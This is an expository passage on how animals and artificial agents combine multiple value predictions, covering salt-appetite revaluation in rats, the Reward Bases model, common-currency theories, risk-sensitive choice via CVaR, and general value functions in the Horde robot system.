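Researchers can use *revaluation* to study how an animal turns many predictions into one choice. They change how much one outcome is worth to the animal and watch whether its choices shift before it can learn anything new. An animal that stored only a total for each option would have to sample the outcome again before its choices shifted.

### Rats that suddenly need salt

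Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, squirted liquid through a tube into the mouths of 12 rats. A metal lever slid out of one wall before each squirt of water three times as salty as the sea, and a lever on the opposite wall slid out before each squirt of sugar water. A third lever predicted nothing. The rats didn't have to press any of the levers, but they soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and retreat from the salt lever, sometimes as far as the opposite wall.

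After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected drugs that imitate the hormonal signals of severe salt loss, which the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached, sniffed and gnawed the salt lever the first time it appeared, and they pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change, so the drugs had not simply made them more excitable. Most of the attraction disappeared once their salt balance had recovered.

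A rat with a single learned value can't do this. If a squirt of salt water is worth −1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the lever's value is −0.9, and it stays there until the rat tastes salt again and finds it pleasant. The rats must have stored information about the salt itself, in addition to how bad it had been.

Dopamine release shows a less complete version of the same effect. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner* (Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues, 2016), eight hungry rats learned to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution. Before some sessions, the rats had unlimited access to one of these rewards for an hour, and they then chose the other more often. After a rat had filled up on pellets, an unexpected squirt of sugar solution raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, but an unexpected pellet did not.

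On the first trial after feeding, before the rat had tasted either reward in its new condition, the cues evoked less dopamine release than usual, by about the same amount for both rewards. Release differed between the rewards only when the lever came out, when it was lower for the reward the rat had just filled up on. Papageorgiou and colleagues conclude that part of the signal updates without new experience, and that the rats had to taste the rewards again to update the rest. They also found no consistent relation between the size of a rat's dopamine response to the cues and its preference between the levers, so the response can't simply be read as the rat's choice.

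Some reward signals may not respond to changes in a reward's value. According to *The reward positivity is insensitive to reinforcer devaluation*, a brain wave that follows rewards in people did not change when a food reward lost its value.

### The Reward Bases model

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, explain the salt result with a small change to the ordinary update rule. The animal learns a separate value Vᵢ for each kind of reward, each with its own prediction error. When it has to choose, it adds up the values, weighting each one by the current need for that reward:

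V(s) = Σ mᵢVᵢ(s)

If a squirt of salt water counts as 1 unit of salt, the trained rat's salt value for the lever is 0.9. When the rat's body has enough salt, the weight m is −1, so the lever is worth −0.9 and the rat retreats. The drugs raise m to +1, which immediately makes the lever worth +0.9. The stored salt value stays at 0.9 because the lever still predicts the same amount of salt.

The weight m could come from an innate circuit that compares the body's salt level with its ideal level. If m is proportional to the shortfall, it is negative when the body has too much salt and positive when it has too little, even in an animal that has never been short of salt before.

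With fixed weights, the model behaves exactly like a scalar learner because of the linear identity. It does better only when needs change, and only if the weights are applied to the learned values. Millidge and colleagues compare it with an earlier model that also keeps separate value functions but multiplies each reward by the current need during learning. That model has to taste the salt again to update its values, because they already include the old need.

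A defender of scalar reward could include the animal's condition in the state, as Hamidi and Deacon suggest. But to learn this preference, an ordinary learner would still have to experience salt while depleted, and the rats never had. The experiment is therefore more relevant to how soon an animal can act on the preference than to whether a scalar can express it.

In a fuller version of the model, need also scales the prediction error. This helps explain why animals that learned about food while full later showed dopamine responses to the food but not to the cue for it. The drawback is that an animal that isn't thirsty will learn little about where the water is, so it will have less to draw on when it gets thirsty.

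Millidge and colleagues also simulated the feeding experiment and reproduced the drop in dopamine on the first trial, but they fitted the need weights to the data and compared the model with the period after the lever came out. The simple form of the model should also show a selective drop at the earlier cue, where the rats showed only a general drop. The match is therefore partial, though data from one trial per rat are too noisy for the mismatch to refute the model.

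### Nineteen cells from one monkey

If the brain learns separate values in this way, different dopamine cells should respond to different kinds of reward. Millidge and colleagues found only one published study that had recorded single dopamine cells while cues predicted clearly different rewards. In it, a monkey saw one of five images, each predicting either a large or small piece of banana or one of three amounts of juice. The researchers had already estimated from the monkey's choices how much it liked each reward, and the large piece of banana and the largest amount of juice ranked highest.

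If every cell carried the same error, a cell that responded strongly to the image for the large drink should also have responded strongly to the image for the large banana piece. Across the 19 cells, the correlation between the two responses was slightly negative, near zero. When Millidge and colleagues shuffled the two kinds of trial 1,000 times, the correlation was higher every time. In 7 of the cells, the effect of value on firing depended on the type of reward, compared with about one expected by chance. These preferences were similar in the first and second halves of the recording session.

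All 19 cells also fired more for rewards the monkey liked more, and most seemed to carry a mixture of the two errors. At least for this monkey, this rules out the simplest version of the model, in which each reward has its own group of cells. A mixture may still be enough for learning. In a simulated network, randomly wired dopamine cells each carried a blend of errors, and the network still learned the correct values for juice and banana. A brain like this would hold separate values, but they could not be found by looking at one cell at a time.

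The sample is the obvious weakness, and Millidge and colleagues call the test preliminary. The monkey's needs also did not vary during the recordings, so the data can help show whether errors are separate, but not whether need weights the values. In addition, the analysis used responses to the images, and under the feature-specific model cells can differ in these responses even if the brain has a single reward. A regression with a separate term for each image fitted worse, after accounting for complexity, than one based on value and reward type, which weakens that explanation. Responses to the banana and juice themselves would be a better test.

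The finding fits the recordings by Grove and colleagues, in which a cell's response to water in the body did not predict its response to food. It fits less well with those by Mamaligas and colleagues, where most cells responded to tones for both food and water.

### Planning instead of stored values

The usual explanation of fast revaluation is *model-based* planning. The animal learns which events follow which, imagines where an option leads and evaluates the imagined outcome. A *model-free* learner, such as one that uses the basic temporal-difference rule, stores only the values it has learned.

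Planning doesn't easily explain the salt result, because a planner that looks up its memory of strong salt finds only an unpleasant taste. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, therefore propose that the lever calls up the outcome's sensory identity, its saltiness, and that the brain evaluates this afresh according to the animal's current state. The Reward Bases model replaces the imagined taste with a stored amount of salt. Both accounts need a prediction specific to salt and an evaluation that doesn't rely on past pleasure, so they are hard to distinguish in an experiment with one lever and one squirt.

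Other experiments can distinguish Reward Bases from a planner. Making an animal ill after it eats a food lowers the value of that food alone, so Reward Bases would need a separate value function for each such food, set up beforehand. A planner needs only to remember which food the cue predicts. Dayan and Berridge also cite experiments in which devaluing an outcome immediately affected cues paired directly with it, but had less effect on cues learned through another cue. In the Reward Bases model, a change in need should affect both, because value stays labeled by reward type as it passes from cue to cue.

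Revaluation often fails, which is a problem for both accounts. After long training, a cue for a food that now disgusts the animal may still make it work for food. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the predicted outcome may blur with practice, from "watermelon" to "something tasty", so that a change in the value of watermelon alone no longer affects it. In other studies, rats that had learned to produce salt by an action didn't work harder for it when depleted until they had tasted salt in that condition. Robinson and Berridge think the distinctive lever made the difference in their experiment, because the cue itself became attractive. If so, their result shows that animals can revalue cues instantly, but it is weaker evidence about deliberate actions.

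In another account, bodily state directly changes how attractive a cue is. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* modifies the cue's learned value by a factor κ, which represents the animal's current condition. One version adds log κ to the learned value, so a cue with a learned value of −1 becomes worth +1 when κ rises from 1 to about 7.4. But the sugar lever became no more attractive in the experiment, so κ must act specifically on salt cues, and the brain must distinguish those cues from others.

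Planning and stored values could easily coexist. Millidge and colleagues don't deny that mammals plan, but point out that fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to bodily needs. Their model, Reward Bases, also uses less memory than the *successor representation*, which records how often the agent can expect to visit each state from every other. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three kinds of object, Reward Bases stored 108 numbers and the successor representation stored 1,296, and the two performed about equally well. However, the successor representation can handle any change in what is rewarding, while Reward Bases handles only changes along its chosen dimensions.

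### A common currency

In 1975, the animal behaviour researchers David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued that behaviours an animal can't perform at the same time must compete for a *behavioural final common path*. Different combinations of causes can make a behaviour equally competitive. For example, a very thirsty animal at a muddy puddle and a slightly thirsty one at a clear stream may have the same tendency to drink. The argument requires the candidate behaviours to compete on a shared scale of strength, but it doesn't show that this scale measures value, or that the brain calculates each behaviour's strength before the competition begins.

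Neuroeconomists, who study the brain with ideas from economics, think the brain converts every option into a *common currency*, a single scale of value, and compares the results. The clearest evidence comes from monkeys choosing between juices. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that chooses equally often between three units of apple juice and one of grape, and so values grape juice three times as much per unit. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad found cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, that track the value of the chosen juice, whichever type it is.

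*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) reports that, in human imaging studies, activity in a neighbouring frontal region and the ventral striatum rises with the expected value of food, money, attractive faces, social rewards and more, and predicts how people trade one for another. One study cited in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* found that activity in part of this frontal region tracked people's exchange rate between money and attractive faces.

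Such correlations don't show whether the region makes the choice. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that weak electrical stimulation of a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex disrupted the comparison between juices without altering the values of the offers. This is good evidence that the monkey compares values there. However, *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that rats' choices stayed intact when researchers silenced the middle part of the region, as they had with the outer part. The results may conflict because the species and tasks differ, or because another region took over in the rats. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* also lists value signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, the dorsomedial striatum and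 the thalamus, and manipulating any of these regions can change choices.

The basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, are a likely place for the final selection. Their output cells continuously inhibit movement centres, and activity in the striatum can lift that inhibition for one action while keeping it on the others. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes how hunger, thirst or salt need could bias this selection towards the relevant reward. These needs might therefore affect the choice only at this last stage, without the cortex first sending a final value.

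It is less clear whether the salt decision depends on dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that dopamine cells respond to salt according to how much the animal needs it, but that blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens did not reduce salt appetite. The dopamine signal may train predictions for later use while another pathway drives the immediate craving.

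### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain usually calculates a common currency. People can instead compare flats by price, for example, stop if one is much cheaper, and otherwise move on to size. In laboratory studies, people tend to look up one attribute at a time across all the options.

An animal could also learn directly what to do. In an *actor-critic* learner, the critic predicts how good each situation is and the actor adjusts the tendency to take each action. If four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the action tendencies may end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0. The learner then gets the most juice possible, but its tendencies no longer show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

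In one experiment, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and separately which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later chose between the option that had brought rewards less often and the one that had brought punishments less often, they tended to pick the one that brought punishments. This fits if they had learned to favour one option in each pair and avoid the other, but is hard to explain if they had learned what each option was worth.

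Hayden and Niv also question the recordings, because anything that influences choice, such as attention, will correlate with value. In an early study, orbitofrontal cells responded weakly to a reward offered alongside a better one and strongly to the same reward offered alongside a worse one, though some later studies found responses that varied less with the other reward. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, in which two cues that each predict 0.1 ml of juice, combined for the first time, should produce the same activity as a single cue for 0.2 ml. They knew of no experiment that had tried it.

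Sripada replies that learners like the actor-critic still use a common currency, because a total reward determines which actions they strengthen. That is true of the algorithms, but it gives up much of the original claim, because the currency then operates during learning and not at the moment of choice. A rat whose action tendencies came from a total reward would keep avoiding the salt lever even after it became short of salt. The salt experiment therefore counts against a pure learned policy, though not against every account without a common currency. An innate rule such as "when short of salt, approach whatever predicts salt" would also produce the result without comparing salt with anything.

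Sripada's reply about shortcuts is stronger. People have to choose which shortcut to use, and the evidence suggests that they weigh its accuracy against the time and effort it takes. In one set of experiments, people planned more when accurate choices earned larger rewards, but not when planning didn't improve accuracy. So the brain may use value to choose which system to trust, even when it can't compare the systems' outputs. It would then combine evaluations in more than one place.

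### Where an artificial agent can combine

The designer of an artificial agent can decide where the combination happens. Suppose an agent has learned how much food and water each of three actions will bring:

| Action | Food | Water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Middle | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Right | 0 | 9 | 9 |

When values are combined in the reward, the agent adds food and water together before it learns and stores only the totals in the last column. It picks the middle option, and if water stops being useful, it keeps picking that option until new experience changes the totals. Training a language model on a single combined score has the same effect, whatever formula combined the scores.

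An agent that stores both columns of values can set the water weight to zero and go left at once. It can also change the combining rule, for example to pick the action whose smaller value is highest. It still lacks some information, because each column describes what follows under the agent's old behaviour, and any reward without a column is missing altogether.

*Q-decomposition*, which Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars proposed in 2003, divides an agent into sub-agents, each with its own reward. Each sub-agent estimates the value of every action, and an arbitrator adds the estimates and picks the action with the highest total. The sub-agents have to learn from the action the whole agent takes next, or they make the mistake that sent the rat into corridor X.

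*W-learning*, which Mark Humphrys developed in the 1990s, chooses an action by vote. Each sub-agent nominates only its preferred action, with a stake equal to how much it would lose if another sub-agent won. Here the food sub-agent nominates left with a stake of 10, and the water sub-agent nominates right with a stake of 9. Left wins, and the agent gets 10 units. The middle would have given it 14, but neither sub-agent nominated it. The designer can add, remove or reweight sub-agents quickly. The sub-agents don't have to measure their rewards precisely on the same scale for every action, but their stakes still have to be comparable.

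**Through constraints.** The agent can seek as much food as possible while getting at least 7 units of water, which again selects the middle. This rule ignores any water beyond the limit, so 7 and 9 units count as equally good. An agent that checks its stored water predictions at each choice can drop the limit and go left immediately. Many constrained agents instead apply the limit during training, by adding a penalty that grows for as long as the agent breaks it. The learned policy then has that limit built in, so changing it requires more training.

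## Choice under risk in animals and in safety-constrained agents

An animal's willingness to gamble can change with its needs, just as the value of salt does. If the animal has stored the distribution of outcomes for each option, not just the average, it can adjust its choices without learning new values. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning in the Brain* (Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a reason why learning distributions may help animals, and cites an experiment in which monkeys' taste for risk depended on how thirsty they were.

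### The average of the worst outcomes

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain reward of 5 and a gamble that yields 12 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. The gamble's average reward is 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 10 = 7.6, so an agent that compares averages always chooses it.

Suppose an agent has ten predictors for each option, and one option pays 12 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. After every outcome, each predictor moves its estimate up or down by a fixed step, however large the error was. While its estimate is between −10 and 12, a predictor that steps up by 1 and down by 9 rises by 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and falls by 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 per trial on average, so it drifts down to −10. A predictor that steps up by 3 and down by 7 rises by 2.4 and falls by 1.4, so it drifts up to 12. This rule learns quantiles of the payoffs, so if the ten predictors are spread evenly from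 pessimistic to optimistic, two end up at −10 and eight at 12.

All ten predictions average 7.6, the lowest five average 3.2, and the lowest two average −10. The agent can become more cautious by averaging only its lowest predictions, which can change its very next choice.

The standard name for this kind of average is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. At level α, it is the average of the worst share α of the outcomes. At α = 1 it equals the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome. Lim and Malik, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022), use a formula that also helps in longer tasks:

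CVaR = the maximum over s of [s − (average shortfall below s)/α]

An outcome z below the threshold s has a shortfall of s − z, and any other outcome has a shortfall of 0. The best threshold separates the worst share α of outcomes from the rest. For the gamble, s = 12 is a best threshold when α is at least 0.2. The average shortfall is then 0.2 × 22 = 4.4, so the CVaR is 12 − 4.4/α.

| α | CVaR of the gamble | CVaR of the certain 5 | Better option |
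|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −10 | 5 | Certain |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 5 | Certain |
| 0.8 | 6.5 | 5 | Gamble |
| 1 | 7.6 | 5 | Gamble |

The preference switches at an α of about 0.63.

Another way to be cautious is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. As *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) points out, this penalizes unusually good outcomes as well as bad ones. A gamble that pays 3.2 with probability 0.8 and 25.2 with probability 0.2 has the same mean and variance as the one above, but the average of its worst 20% of outcomes is 3.2 instead of −10.

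### Risky choices by people and rats

In *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain* (2012), Niv, Edlund and colleagues scanned 16 people while they played coloured slot machines. One machine always paid 20 cents, one always paid 40, two paid nothing, and a risky one paid 40 cents or nothing with equal odds. The players had to learn the payoffs by playing. In 30 of the trials, they chose between the certain 20 cents and the risky machine.

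An ordinary learner would value these two machines equally. The researchers compared it with two learners that can dislike risk. The first values each extra cent less than the one before, so 40 cents might count as only 30 and the risky machine as 15. The second learns faster from disappointments than from good surprises, like the pessimistic predictors in the dopamine studies. With a learning rate of 0.1 for good surprises and 0.2 for bad ones, its value for the risky machine settles at 40 × 0.1/0.3 = 13.3. The machine that always pays 40 cents helps to distinguish these learners, because only the first values it at less than 40.

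Blood flow in the nucleus accumbens closely followed a prediction error. When a machine appears unannounced, that error equals the machine's learned value, so the researchers could estimate the learned values from the scans. These values were sensitive to risk and changed with people's willingness to choose the risky machine. Diminishing returns on money did not fully explain this sensitivity to risk. In Mahajan and Seymour's summary, the learner with two learning rates fitted the choices best, and the more risk-averse people learned faster from disappointments.

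However, this learner stores only one number per machine. A value of 13.3 could come from a gamble or from a guaranteed 13.3, so a player who became bolder could not tell from the number which machine's value to raise. The experiment is good evidence that risk affects learning, but weak evidence that people store a distribution.

In *Nucleus accumbens D2R cells signal prior outcomes and control risky decision-making* (2016), Zalocusky, Ramakrishnan and colleagues intervened as rats chose between two levers. The safe lever gave 50 microlitres of sugar water. The risky one gave 10 microlitres with 75% probability and 170 with 25%, so it also averaged 50. Most rats preferred the safe lever, a minority preferred the risky one, and each rat's preference was stable from day to day. The two groups reacted similarly to wins, but the rats that preferred the safe lever reacted more strongly to losses.

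A rat started each trial by keeping its nose in a port for a second. During that second, accumbens cells with D2 dopamine receptors were more active if the previous trial had ended in a loss. This happened even when only one lever was about to appear, so the signal didn't simply reflect a plan to choose the safe option. The relative size of the signal after a loss accounted for 86% of the variation in risk preference across rats, but the sample was very small, with only six animals.

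When light activated these cells during the same second, eight risk-seeking rats chose the risky lever less often than eight controls, and the effect appeared on the stimulated trials themselves. Stimulating the cells while the rat collected its reward had much less effect. Stimulation did not change the choices of twenty risk-averse rats, perhaps because they already rarely chose the risky lever.

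These results fit the model in which D2 cells learn pessimistic predictions and fire more when those predictions are low. The speed of the effect also suggests that an animal's attitude to risk can change without new learning. But the recorded signal may be just a memory of the last loss, and a rat could avoid an option that recently disappointed it without learning a distribution of rewards.

Drug studies suggest that dopamine's effect on risk-taking depends on the brain region and the kind of risk. Zalocusky and colleagues found that pramipexole, a drug that activates D2-type receptors, increased risky choices when they infused it into the accumbens but not into the orbitofrontal cortex. Some Parkinson's patients who take such drugs develop gambling problems. According to *Intersection of effort and risk*, a review of animal and brain research, activating D2 receptors also made rats favour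 large, uncertain rewards in another laboratory's task. When the large reward came with a risk of a foot shock, the same kind of drug made rats more cautious. In *Dynamic risk control by human nucleus accumbens*, Nachev's team reports that electrical stimulation of the whole accumbens, which doesn't single out D2 cells, led human patients to make riskier choices.

The background level of dopamine, as opposed to its bursts and dips, may bias what animals learn about risk. *Tonic dopamine and biases in value learning* (Romero Pinto and Uchida, 2023) presents a model based on the different sensitivities of D1 and D2 receptors. At normal levels, dopamine occupies most D2 receptors and few D1 receptors, which would explain why D1 cells learn mainly from bursts and D2 cells from dips. In the simplest binding curve, the occupied share of receptors is c/(c + K), where c is the dopamine concentration.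 The model uses a K of 1,000 nanomolar for D1 and 10 nanomolar for D2.

| Background dopamine | Burst of 25: change in D1 occupancy | Dip of 25: change in D2 occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 nanomolar | +2.2 points | −11.9 points |
| 100 nanomolar | +2.0 points | −2.7 points |

Doubling the background dopamine level barely affects learning from good surprises but greatly weakens learning from disappointments, so the animal becomes too optimistic. Romero Pinto and Uchida conclude that this mechanism can explain biased value learning in both mice and people, and suggest that it contributes to psychiatric symptoms. Other researchers question whether the receptors differ as much as the model assumes, although signals inside the two classes of cell respond to dopamine bursts and dips as the model requires.

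If the model is right, background dopamine changes values only through learning, so an over-optimistic mouse would keep its inflated values until experience corrected them. Faster changes would need another mechanism. *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking* (Moeller, Grohn and colleagues, 2021) derives one from a theory of the basal ganglia, in which pleasant surprises make people seek risk and unpleasant ones make them avoid it. The paper's behavioural experiment supports this link.

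None of these experiments shows that animals consult a stored distribution when they choose. The mice whose striatum distinguished certain from variable water only smelled an odour and waited, and had no choice to make. We can therefore only infer that the brain uses this code to make risky choices. Lowet and colleagues' 2020 review listed the link to choice as a prediction that still needed testing, and suggested that making dopamine cells more optimistic should make animals seek risk. In a test closer to the salt experiment, researchers would train animals on gambles, change their attitude to risk and then observe their first choice.

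The brain could also track risk without storing a full distribution of outcomes. Kim, Hellrung and colleagues (2025), in *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error*, asked 41 people to rate cues and outcomes. Activity in the anterior insula, a region of cortex deep in the side of the brain, tracked errors in the participants' predictions of risk. A brain with one predictor for the average and another for the risk could make many of the same choices as one that stores the full distribution.

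### Agents that choose by quantiles

Will Dabney and other DeepMind researchers built an early agent of this kind in 2018. Their network learned to predict any chosen quantile of the return, and it could play Atari games cautiously by giving more weight to the low quantiles. Lim and Malik note that the results did not always match the team's expectations.

Lowet and colleagues' review reports that learning distributions improved one well-known agent's performance on Atari by up to two and a half times. The improved versions still chose the action with the highest mean, so their success is not evidence that distributional agents handle risk well. The benefit probably comes from what the network learns about the game. An ordinary network isn't trained to distinguish two situations with the same average return, but a distributional network is if the spreads of their returns differ.

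Changing an agent's attitude to risk is harder in a long task than in a single gamble, because a learned distribution, like any stored value, describes the outcomes of the agent's old behaviour. According to *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021), earlier risk-sensitive agents learned a policy for only one measure of risk at a time. The study's navigation agent takes the desired level of risk as an extra input, so one network covers a range of attitudes.

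A subtler problem is that an agent that picks the action with the best CVaR at every step can end up with a lower CVaR over the whole task than it could have had. Suppose a foraging rat judges its options by the worst 40% of outcomes. Half the time, it finds a meal worth 10 and goes home. Otherwise it comes to a second place, where it can take 1 for certain or an even chance of 10 or nothing. The worst 40% of the gamble is all nothing, so the rat takes the 1. Its trips then bring 10 half the time and 1 otherwise, and the worst 40% average 1. If it always gambled at the second place, it would get nothing on 25% of trips and 10 on the rest, and the worst 40% would average (0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 10)/0.4 = 3.75.

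The rat is too cautious because it has already had bad luck by the time it reaches the second place, and there it considers only the worst 40% of what can follow. Lim and Malik prove that this common method can fail to find the policy with the best CVaR over an episode, even if that policy depends only on the current state. It can also miss the best policy under a *nested* definition, which applies CVaR afresh at every step. Nested CVaR can also make an agent too cautious in some tasks and too optimistic in others.

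The remedy uses the threshold s from the CVaR formula. The agent starts with the threshold for the whole episode, subtracts each reward it receives (adjusting for discounting), and picks the action with the smallest average shortfall below the remaining threshold. In the foraging example, the best plan has a threshold of 10. The rat has earned nothing when it reaches the second place, so the threshold is still 10. Taking the 1 would leave a shortfall of 9, while the gamble has an average shortfall of 5, so the rat gambles.

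The agent has to remember the threshold, much as Skalse and Abate's theorem would suggest. Lim and Malik's guarantee covers only tasks whose best policy does not need this memory, and they did not prove that learning always converges.

They tested the method in three settings:

- **A three-step task.** Each step offered a reward averaging 1 with a standard deviation of 1, or one averaging 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The risky reward is the better choice at every step if α is above about 0.63. The step-by-step method avoided it at the last step unless α was above about 0.83.
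- **Stock options.** The agents learned when to exercise options on ten large American companies, using simulated prices based on data from 2005 to 2015. On real prices from 2016 to 2019, the new method achieved a better CVaR than the step-by-step method, especially at low α.
- **The Atari game Asterix.** After 30 million steps of training with α = 0.25, the new method had the best CVaR overall across three training runs. The step-by-step method did worse than an agent that ignored risk, on both the mean and the CVaR.

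The Atari result comes from one game and three runs, and bad outcomes caused no real damage in any of these tests. Research on the objective continues, for example in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026).

### Limits on cost

Constrained agents seek reward within a limit, which can apply to the expected total of a separate harm signal. The designer has to measure harms such as collisions and set the limit, but doesn't have to decide how much reward would offset a collision.

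A limit on average cost can still permit rare disasters. If 99 trips out of 100 cost nothing and one costs 100, the average cost is 1, the same as if every trip cost 1. But the costliest 5% of trips average 20 in the first case and 1 in the second. An agent that learned the distribution of its costs could limit the average over the costliest 5% instead.

Mahajan and Seymour cite theoretical work showing that tighter constraints slow an agent's learning to collect reward, and a proof that sensitivity to risk also requires more data. They suggest that animals face the same trade-off, and that a separate fear system may enforce something like a soft limit on pain while another system seeks reward. In their account, keeping punishment in its own value system also prevents later rewards, however large, from overwriting a fear memory. Wang and colleagues built this division into a wheeled robot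 that navigated mazes, and learning to avoid pain early helped it reach its goals later.

### Chance and ignorance

An agent can be unsure of an outcome because the world is random or because it has too little experience. More experience reduces only the second kind of uncertainty. Someone who has flipped a fair coin a thousand times knows the odds but still can't predict the next flip. Lowet and colleagues point out that, once an agent has enough experience, the learned distribution captures the irreducible randomness of the environment. They treat uncertainty about the current state, the value estimates and the agent's own policy separately.

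A distribution learned only from outcomes doesn't capture an agent's uncertainty from having too little experience. Suppose an agent has tried a gamble only twice, and the gamble yields 12 with probability 0.8 and −10 otherwise. With probability 0.8² = 64%, the agent has seen only 12. With enough updates on those two trials, all its predictors settle at 12, its CVaR is 12 at every α, and the most cautious agent takes the gamble as readily as the least cautious. The problem is much worse with rare disasters. If an action ends in disaster once in 1,000 tries on average, an agent that has tried it 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never having seen one.

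Some simple measures of uncertainty don't separate randomness from unfamiliarity. Mahajan and Seymour describe an agent that keeps a running average of the size of its prediction errors and prefers actions with small errors. They compare this with a signal in the brain that may strengthen fear responses. But if a fair coin pays 10 or nothing, an agent that has learned to expect the average of 5 will still be off by 5 on every flip. An agent that avoids large errors will therefore avoid familiar gambles along with unfamiliar places. But if it has tried a gamble only twice and won both times, it may not avoid it.

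Mahajan and Seymour also discuss planners that account for their own uncertainty. A *robust* planner picks the policy with the best worst-case result across every model of the world compatible with its evidence. Suppose it must choose between a certain 5 and a gamble that pays either 12 or −10 at unknown odds, and it rules out any odds that would have made the outcomes it has seen less than 5% likely. After two wins, a 78% chance of losing is still possible, which would make the gamble worth about −5, so the planner takes the certain 5. It needs eight wins in a row before the gamble is worth more than 5 under the worst remaining odds.

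An agent can also include its beliefs in the distribution. If it thinks a new object might be dangerous, it can imagine outcomes for both a dangerous and a safe object and compute the CVaR over all of them, which then reflects both chance and ignorance. Shen and Dayan modelled mice exploring an unfamiliar object in this way. Their model covered the whole range from brave to timid animals, but only when it included both a level of caution and a prior belief about danger. A timid mouse may therefore be more averse to bad outcomes or just more convinced that the object is dangerous.

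Training several copies of a predictor separately is an easier way to detect gaps in an agent's knowledge, because the copies' predictions tend to differ where data are scarce. Some developers penalize disagreement between reward models for this reason. However, copies trained on the same two wins may all predict 12. The robust planner avoids this mistake only because someone specified −10 as a possible outcome.

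## Simulated agents that learn several value functions

Animal experiments can't easily show what separate predictions are good for, because nobody can produce two mice that differ only in how many value functions they have. Researchers can come closer to this comparison with artificial agents, by giving two of them the same network and the same experience and changing only what they learn to predict. Most published comparisons changed something else as well, so when the agent with more predictors performs better, it takes some work to see why. Its targets may have been easier to learn, it may have explored more, or the extra training may have given its network a better internal description of the world.

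### General value functions

An ordinary value function answers one question, which is how much reward will follow. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, turned it into a template for questions about anything an agent can measure. A general value function (GVF) has four parts:

- *Policy*, π: the behaviour that the question is about, which need not be what the agent is doing now.
- *Signal*, r: any number the agent can measure, added up step by step.
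- *Horizon*, γ: a number between 0 and 1 for each state. On arriving in state s, the count stops with probability 1 − γ(s).
- *Final payoff*, z: a number added once, when the count stops.

If the count stops at step T, the value is the expected total

E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T + z_T]

for an agent that follows π. With reward as the signal, a constant γ and no final payoff, this is the familiar discounted value, because the reward at the second step counts only if the count has survived one chance to stop, the third only if it has survived two, and so on.

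Suppose a designer wants to know how long a robot has before it hits a wall. The policy is "always drive forward", the signal is 1 at every step, and the final payoff is 0. The horizon γ is 0 when the front proximity sensor passes a threshold and 1 everywhere else. The update is the usual one with 1 in place of the reward:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[1 + γ(s′)V(s′) − V(s)]

The value settles at the number of steps to the threshold, so if a step lasts 30 milliseconds, a value of 40 means the threshold is 1.2 seconds away. To predict instead whether the obstacle ahead is a person, the designer sets the signal to 0 and the final reward to 1 for a person and 0 for a wall. The value is then the probability that the obstacle is a person.

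*General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) uses a list of such predictors to estimate how long a machine will keep working and how it will fail. Its definition of them requires only a process that moves from state to state, without actions or rewards.

### Many predictors on one robot

Sutton and colleagues tried the idea on the Critterbot, a comma-shaped robot on three wheels with sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and nearby obstacles. Their system, Horde, consists of many small learners called *demons*, each with one GVF. A robot can follow only one policy at a time, but its demons learn about many, so each demon has to learn from whatever short stretches of behaviour match its own policy. This is *off-policy* learning, and methods that do it reliably with approximate value functions were only a few years old at the time.

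The time-to-wall demon learned while the robot cycled between driving forward, reversing and resting, and its predictions closely matched the actual times. Another demon predicted how long a spinning wheel would take to stop. The team ran the robot on carpet, then suspended in the air, then on a wood floor, and the prediction adjusted after each change. In a third test, eight demons each learned to maximize a different sensor reading while the robot spun at random for 100,000 steps, a little under three hours. All eight came close to the best possible performance. A single demon in control of the robot needed about 25,000 steps to learn, so training the eight in turn would have taken about twice as long. The time saved should grow with the number of demons, since extra demons need no extra driving.

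Horde also ran thousands of demons in real time on laptops, which showed that learning many predictions takes little computation. The two prediction tests used only one demon each, and the largest learning test used eight. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012) notes that the original work included no experiments on whether the system learns well at scale. Sutton and colleagues also say they made only suggestive comments about how an agent would use all this knowledge. Other experiments were needed to test whether the predictions improve an agent's choices.

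### Successor features

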